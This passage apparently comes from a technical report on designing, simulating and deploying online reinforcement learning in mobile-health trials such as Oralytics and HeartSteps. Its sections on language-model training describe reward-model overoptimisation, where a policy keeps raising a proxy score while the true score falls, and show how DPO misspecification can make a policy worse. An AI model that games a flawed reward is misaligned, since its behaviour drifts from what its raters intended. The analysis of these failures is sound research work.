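| Zero-inflated, shared model | 108.4 | 110.5 | 100.8 | 103.4 |
| Linear, separate models | 103.7 | 105.6 | 97.2 | 99.7 |
| Zero-inflated, separate models | 107.2 | 109.4 | 100.0 | 102.6 |

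The shared linear model came first in all four worlds and gave the best results for the quarter of users who brushed least. But it beat the shared zero-inflated model by only about 0.6 seconds, and each average has a standard error of 0.5 to 0.6 seconds. Sharing made a much larger difference, improving the linear learner by 4 to 6 seconds, even where users responded differently to messages.

Trella and colleagues had expected the zero-inflated learner to win because its model fits the many zeros better. They suggest that it lost because it has more parameters and so needs more data. The table does not fit this explanation well, because the zero-inflated learner won by about 3 seconds when each user had a separate model, which is when data are scarcest. The simulations support choosing a shared linear model, mainly because it did no worse and is easier to compute, but they don't show that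 simple models always win when data are scarce. The team also notes giving the linear learner the noise variance of the real data, which a deployed learner would have to estimate.

In early tests, the team used the same data to build the simulator and to set the learner's prior, so the learner hardly needed to learn anything to do well. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022) avoided this by using one earlier study for the prior and another for the simulator. The prior in the final design came from a pilot with nine participants who did receive messages.

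### What the deployed trial showed

The oral health trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 participants. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang et al., 2024) analyses the 72 whose data the system saved correctly.

The deployed learner did not always run as it had in simulation, because the service that ran it went down twice, for two days each time. Each outage affected more than 20 people. Every morning, the team sent each phone a schedule for all the remaining days, so that during an outage the app could follow the last schedule it had received. If the system could not build a schedule, it sent each message with probability 0.5.

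The team then rebuilt its simulator from the trial's data and repeated the comparison between shared and separate models. The shared model did better again, averaging 69.7 seconds against 69.4 for separate models. Over 500 simulated trials this difference is statistically clear, but it is less than a tenth of the advantage in the 2022 simulations. The two comparisons used different priors and slightly different outcomes, and a good prior reduces the need to share data. The earlier simulator had correctly predicted the better design but was a poor guide to the size of its advantage.

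To check whether the algorithm had learned anything, the team examined its estimate of a message's effect in 16 situations. For each situation, the team ran the algorithm 500 times in a simulated world where messages had no effect in that situation. The real estimate rose well above the simulated ones in the evening for people who brushed poorly, had received few messages and had not opened the app the day before, which is good evidence that the algorithm had found a real benefit. The estimate also rose in the morning for similar people who had received more messages. That rise would have looked like learning without this check, but the simulated estimates often rose just as much by chance.

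These analyses do not measure whether the algorithm made people brush better. Trella and colleagues leave that to the trial's planned primary analysis.

A more serious mismatch concerned timing. The system scheduled its messages based on the usual brushing times that participants had reported at the start. Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, found 1,808 half-day windows in which a participant both received a message and brushed. In 47.6% of them, the brushing came first, so the message could not have affected that session. In the 2022 worlds, a message had its effect whenever the learner sent one. All four worlds shared this assumption, so comparing them could not reveal the problem.

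One solution is to predict when each person will brush and send the message earlier if the prediction is uncertain. *SigmaScheduling* (Gazi, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) proposed sending the message a fixed number of standard deviations before the predicted time. Gullapalli and colleagues compared a Bayesian linear regression, a decision tree and a neural network as predictors. They measured coverage, the share of brushing sessions that began within a set number of hours after the scheduled time. The linear model had the highest coverage at every limit for which any method significantly beat the reported times. With a five-hour limit, coverage rose from 53% with the reported times to about 70%.

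This case also allows a rare comparison of simulated and deployed results. In the simulator fitted most closely to the first trial's data, the linear model with uncertainty raised five-hour coverage by 14.3 percentage points. Among the first 20 participants to finish a new trial, it raised coverage by 14.2 points. With so few participants, such close agreement is partly luck. The comparison may also favour the new method, because messages sent at the predicted times can draw brushing towards those times but not towards the reported ones. Still, the simulator had an advantage over the 2022 worlds, because its designers had real data on the quantity they wanted to predict, whereas in 2022 they had to invent the effect of a message.

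### HeartSteps

The team behind HeartSteps, the activity app in Guo and Xu's simulation, also used data from the app's first version to design the algorithm for the second version, which went into the field in June 2019. According to *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019), the team used those data to choose the features, the prior and the tuning parameters, and to build a simulated test for comparing the algorithm with an ordinary Thompson sampling bandit.

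*Did we personalize?* (2023) describes how 91 people with mild high blood pressure used the HeartSteps app. For the first week, the app sent suggestions with fixed probabilities, so the data from that week did not depend on the learning algorithm's model. The algorithm then took over. The reward was the logarithm of the step count, so a single day with an unusually long walk had less influence on the estimates. The app sent nothing when a suggestion would have been unethical or impossible. The Oralytics team took its method of checking for chance patterns from this work.

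### Reward models in language-model training

A health app observes real brushing or walking, but developers often train language models to score well on a reward model, a network fitted to human ratings of responses. Human ratings are too slow and expensive to collect for every response during training, so errors in the reward model can go unnoticed.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied these errors by replacing the human raters with a model. Their experiment had four steps:

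1. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters labels which response in each pair is better.
2. Smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learn from these labels.
3. A language model is optimised against a proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by generating n responses and keeping the one that the proxy scores highest (best-of-n).
4. The gold model scores the result.

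The gold model plays the part of the data-generating process, so the researchers know the true reward of every response. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. The gain in gold score closely followed these curves:

- Best-of-n: d(α − βd)
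- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Larger proxies and more labels gave better gold scores. For best-of-n, the curve peaks at d = α/(2β). For illustration, suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25. The gain then peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 responses. Choosing the best of 10,000 gives a gain of only 0.81, although the proxy rates the chosen response higher. A wider search finds better responses, but it also finds more that the proxy overrates.

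A penalty for moving away from the original policy did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance, compared with stopping earlier. This result is consistent with the bounds of Hong and colleagues, which require a known limit on the reward model's error and do not compare the penalty with early stopping.

The experiment has the same limitation as the Neural Testbed, because the true judge and the learners were all neural networks of a similar kind. Human raters disagree with each other, get tired and can be misled by confident answers. The shape of the curves is therefore better evidence about real training than the values of α and β are.

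### Preference optimisation without a reward model

A newer analysis concerns direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that skips the separate reward model. DPO treats the policy itself as a statement about rewards. If π₀ is the original model and π the trained one, the implied reward of response a is

β log(π(a)/π₀(a)),

where β now sets the strength of the penalty for leaving π₀. DPO adjusts π until the implied rewards predict the raters' choices as well as possible. The prediction uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers one response to another is a logistic function of the difference in their rewards.

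*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) treats this as an estimation problem. With enough ratings, DPO picks the implied reward r that minimises

Σ n(a, a′) × KL(true preference between a and a′, preference predicted by r),

where n(a, a′) is the number of times raters compared the two responses. DPO is misspecified if no policy in its class implies the true rewards. The result is then a best-fitting wrong model, and it depends on which responses the raters happened to compare.

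The analysis also shows that the implied reward is approximately linear for small changes in the network's weights. Its features are the gradients of log π₀(a), which measure how sensitive each response's probability is to each weight. Even a very large language model trained with DPO therefore resembles a linear learner with a great many features while its weights stay close to their starting values.

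A small example shows the possible damage. Three responses have true rewards of 1, 0 and 2. The policy has a single weight θ, and its probabilities are proportional to 1, exp(θ) and exp(3θ). θ starts at 0, so each response starts with probability 1/3, and β = 1. No value of θ implies the true rewards, because they rank the second response lowest and the third highest, while the policy can only rank the responses in the order listed or in reverse.

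| Author's own calculation, unlimited ratings | Probability of the best response | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, all pairs compared equally often | 56% | 1.30 |
| DPO, 90% of comparisons between responses 1 and 2 | 17% | 0.82 |
| Reinforcement learning with the true rewards | 68% | 1.48 |

In the third row, the raters' choices are all consistent with the true rewards, and the remaining comparisons still show that response 3 is best. But most of the data concern responses 1 and 2, and only a negative θ can fit those, which also lowers the probability of response 3. More ratings in the same proportions would not help.

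A separate reward model with one stored score per response would learn the true rewards from either set of comparisons, and reinforcement learning could then reach the result in the table's last row. With real language models, the separate reward model is also misspecified, as Gao and colleagues' curves illustrate. A real policy also has far more weights than the one in the example, so the table shows that DPO can make a policy worse, but not how often it does.

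### Practices that the evidence supports

Several simulators are more informative than one if they differ in ways that could change the decision. In the Oralytics comparison, four simulators gave the same ranking, which supported a shared model even for users who respond differently. But a fifth simulator in which some messages arrived after brushing would probably have been more useful than any of the four. Designers can find such variants by listing the features all their simulators share and identifying those that have never been observed. They should also avoid using the same data for the simulator and the prior.

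A context-free baseline, which keeps only an average reward for each action, shows whether using the context helps. In Guo and Xu's two-context example, the linear learner did no better than random choice, while this baseline would have found the best action. All the Oralytics candidates in 2022 used the context, so comparing them cannot show how much the features contributed. A simple baseline can also show which people do worse under a more complex method. In Gullapalli and colleagues' study, the predicted times did worse than the reported ones for one participant with very irregular habits.

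Making a fixed share of choices at random allows later analysis, provided the system records the probabilities. With the 2022 limits of 0.35 and 0.75, inverse-probability weighting multiplies no observation by more than 4. With 1% exploration, as in the two-context example, some observations get a weight of 100. Random choices also reduce reward. If a message always added 10 seconds of brushing, withholding it a quarter of the time would lose 2.5 seconds per decision on average. Nor do random choices correct the learner's model. In the self-confirming example, the learner became more certain of the wrong model even though it chose at random in 10% of rounds.

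Monitoring has to cover predictions as well as software. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes the systems that monitored Oralytics and a second app, MiWaves. These systems raised an alarm if the algorithm crashed, received malformed data, sent far too many or too few messages, or used probabilities outside the permitted limits. Staff also discovered that a server had sent some Oralytics participants blank schedules, and that one MiWaves participant had received the option meant for another. Such checks are worthwhile, but a learner with a badly wrong reward model could pass all of them.

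The simulations of Safe-FALCON show that comparing rewards with predictions can catch some of these errors. Testing each action in each common situation would catch more. With a standard deviation of 75 seconds, an error of 10 seconds takes about 225 decisions to detect at two standard errors. The 72 participants in the Oralytics analysis provided about 10,000 decisions, or 315 for each action in each of 16 situations if evenly spread. By the end of the trial, there would be enough decisions to test a shared model, but far too few to test a separate model for each person. With 32 tests, one or two would give a false alarm even if the model were right, so the designers need a stricter threshold or a second check before they act. In a registered trial, they must also decide in advance what the system will do after an alarm, as the Oralytics team did for software failures.

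### Simple models in deployment

The case for a simple model is strongest when each person provides little data and the rewards are noisy. In the Oralytics simulations, a shared linear model did at least as well as a more realistic one, and it beat a neural network at predicting brushing times. An exact posterior also removes the risk that training fails to converge. Health experts can inspect the model's few coefficients and object to any that make no sense.

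These comparisons, however, included few serious competitors. The Oralytics team did not test a neural learner for choosing messages, and the network that predicted brushing times was pretrained on other participants but had at most 140 windows from each person to learn from. A model trained in advance on many other problems needs much less new data. On records from Drink Less, another mobile-health trial, the pretrained transformer of Tan and colleagues had a higher estimated value than linear Thompson sampling. The number of decisions also matters. A news site with millions of visitors a day soon has enough data to fit a flexible model, and from then on it loses clicks on every page if it keeps using a linear model, because of the approximation error.

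A team that deploys the same system repeatedly can start with a simple model and enlarge it as data accumulate. Gazi and colleagues describe deployment as a cycle in which researchers analyse each round of data before designing the next algorithm. They also warn that participants and technology change between rounds, so a richer model fitted to old data may no longer describe how people use the app. The new Oralytics trial partly follows this cycle. Its designers used the first trial's data to choose a linear model of brushing times and set its priors. But the trial's algorithm does not learn whether a message will help, since it sends each one with a fixed probability of 0.5.
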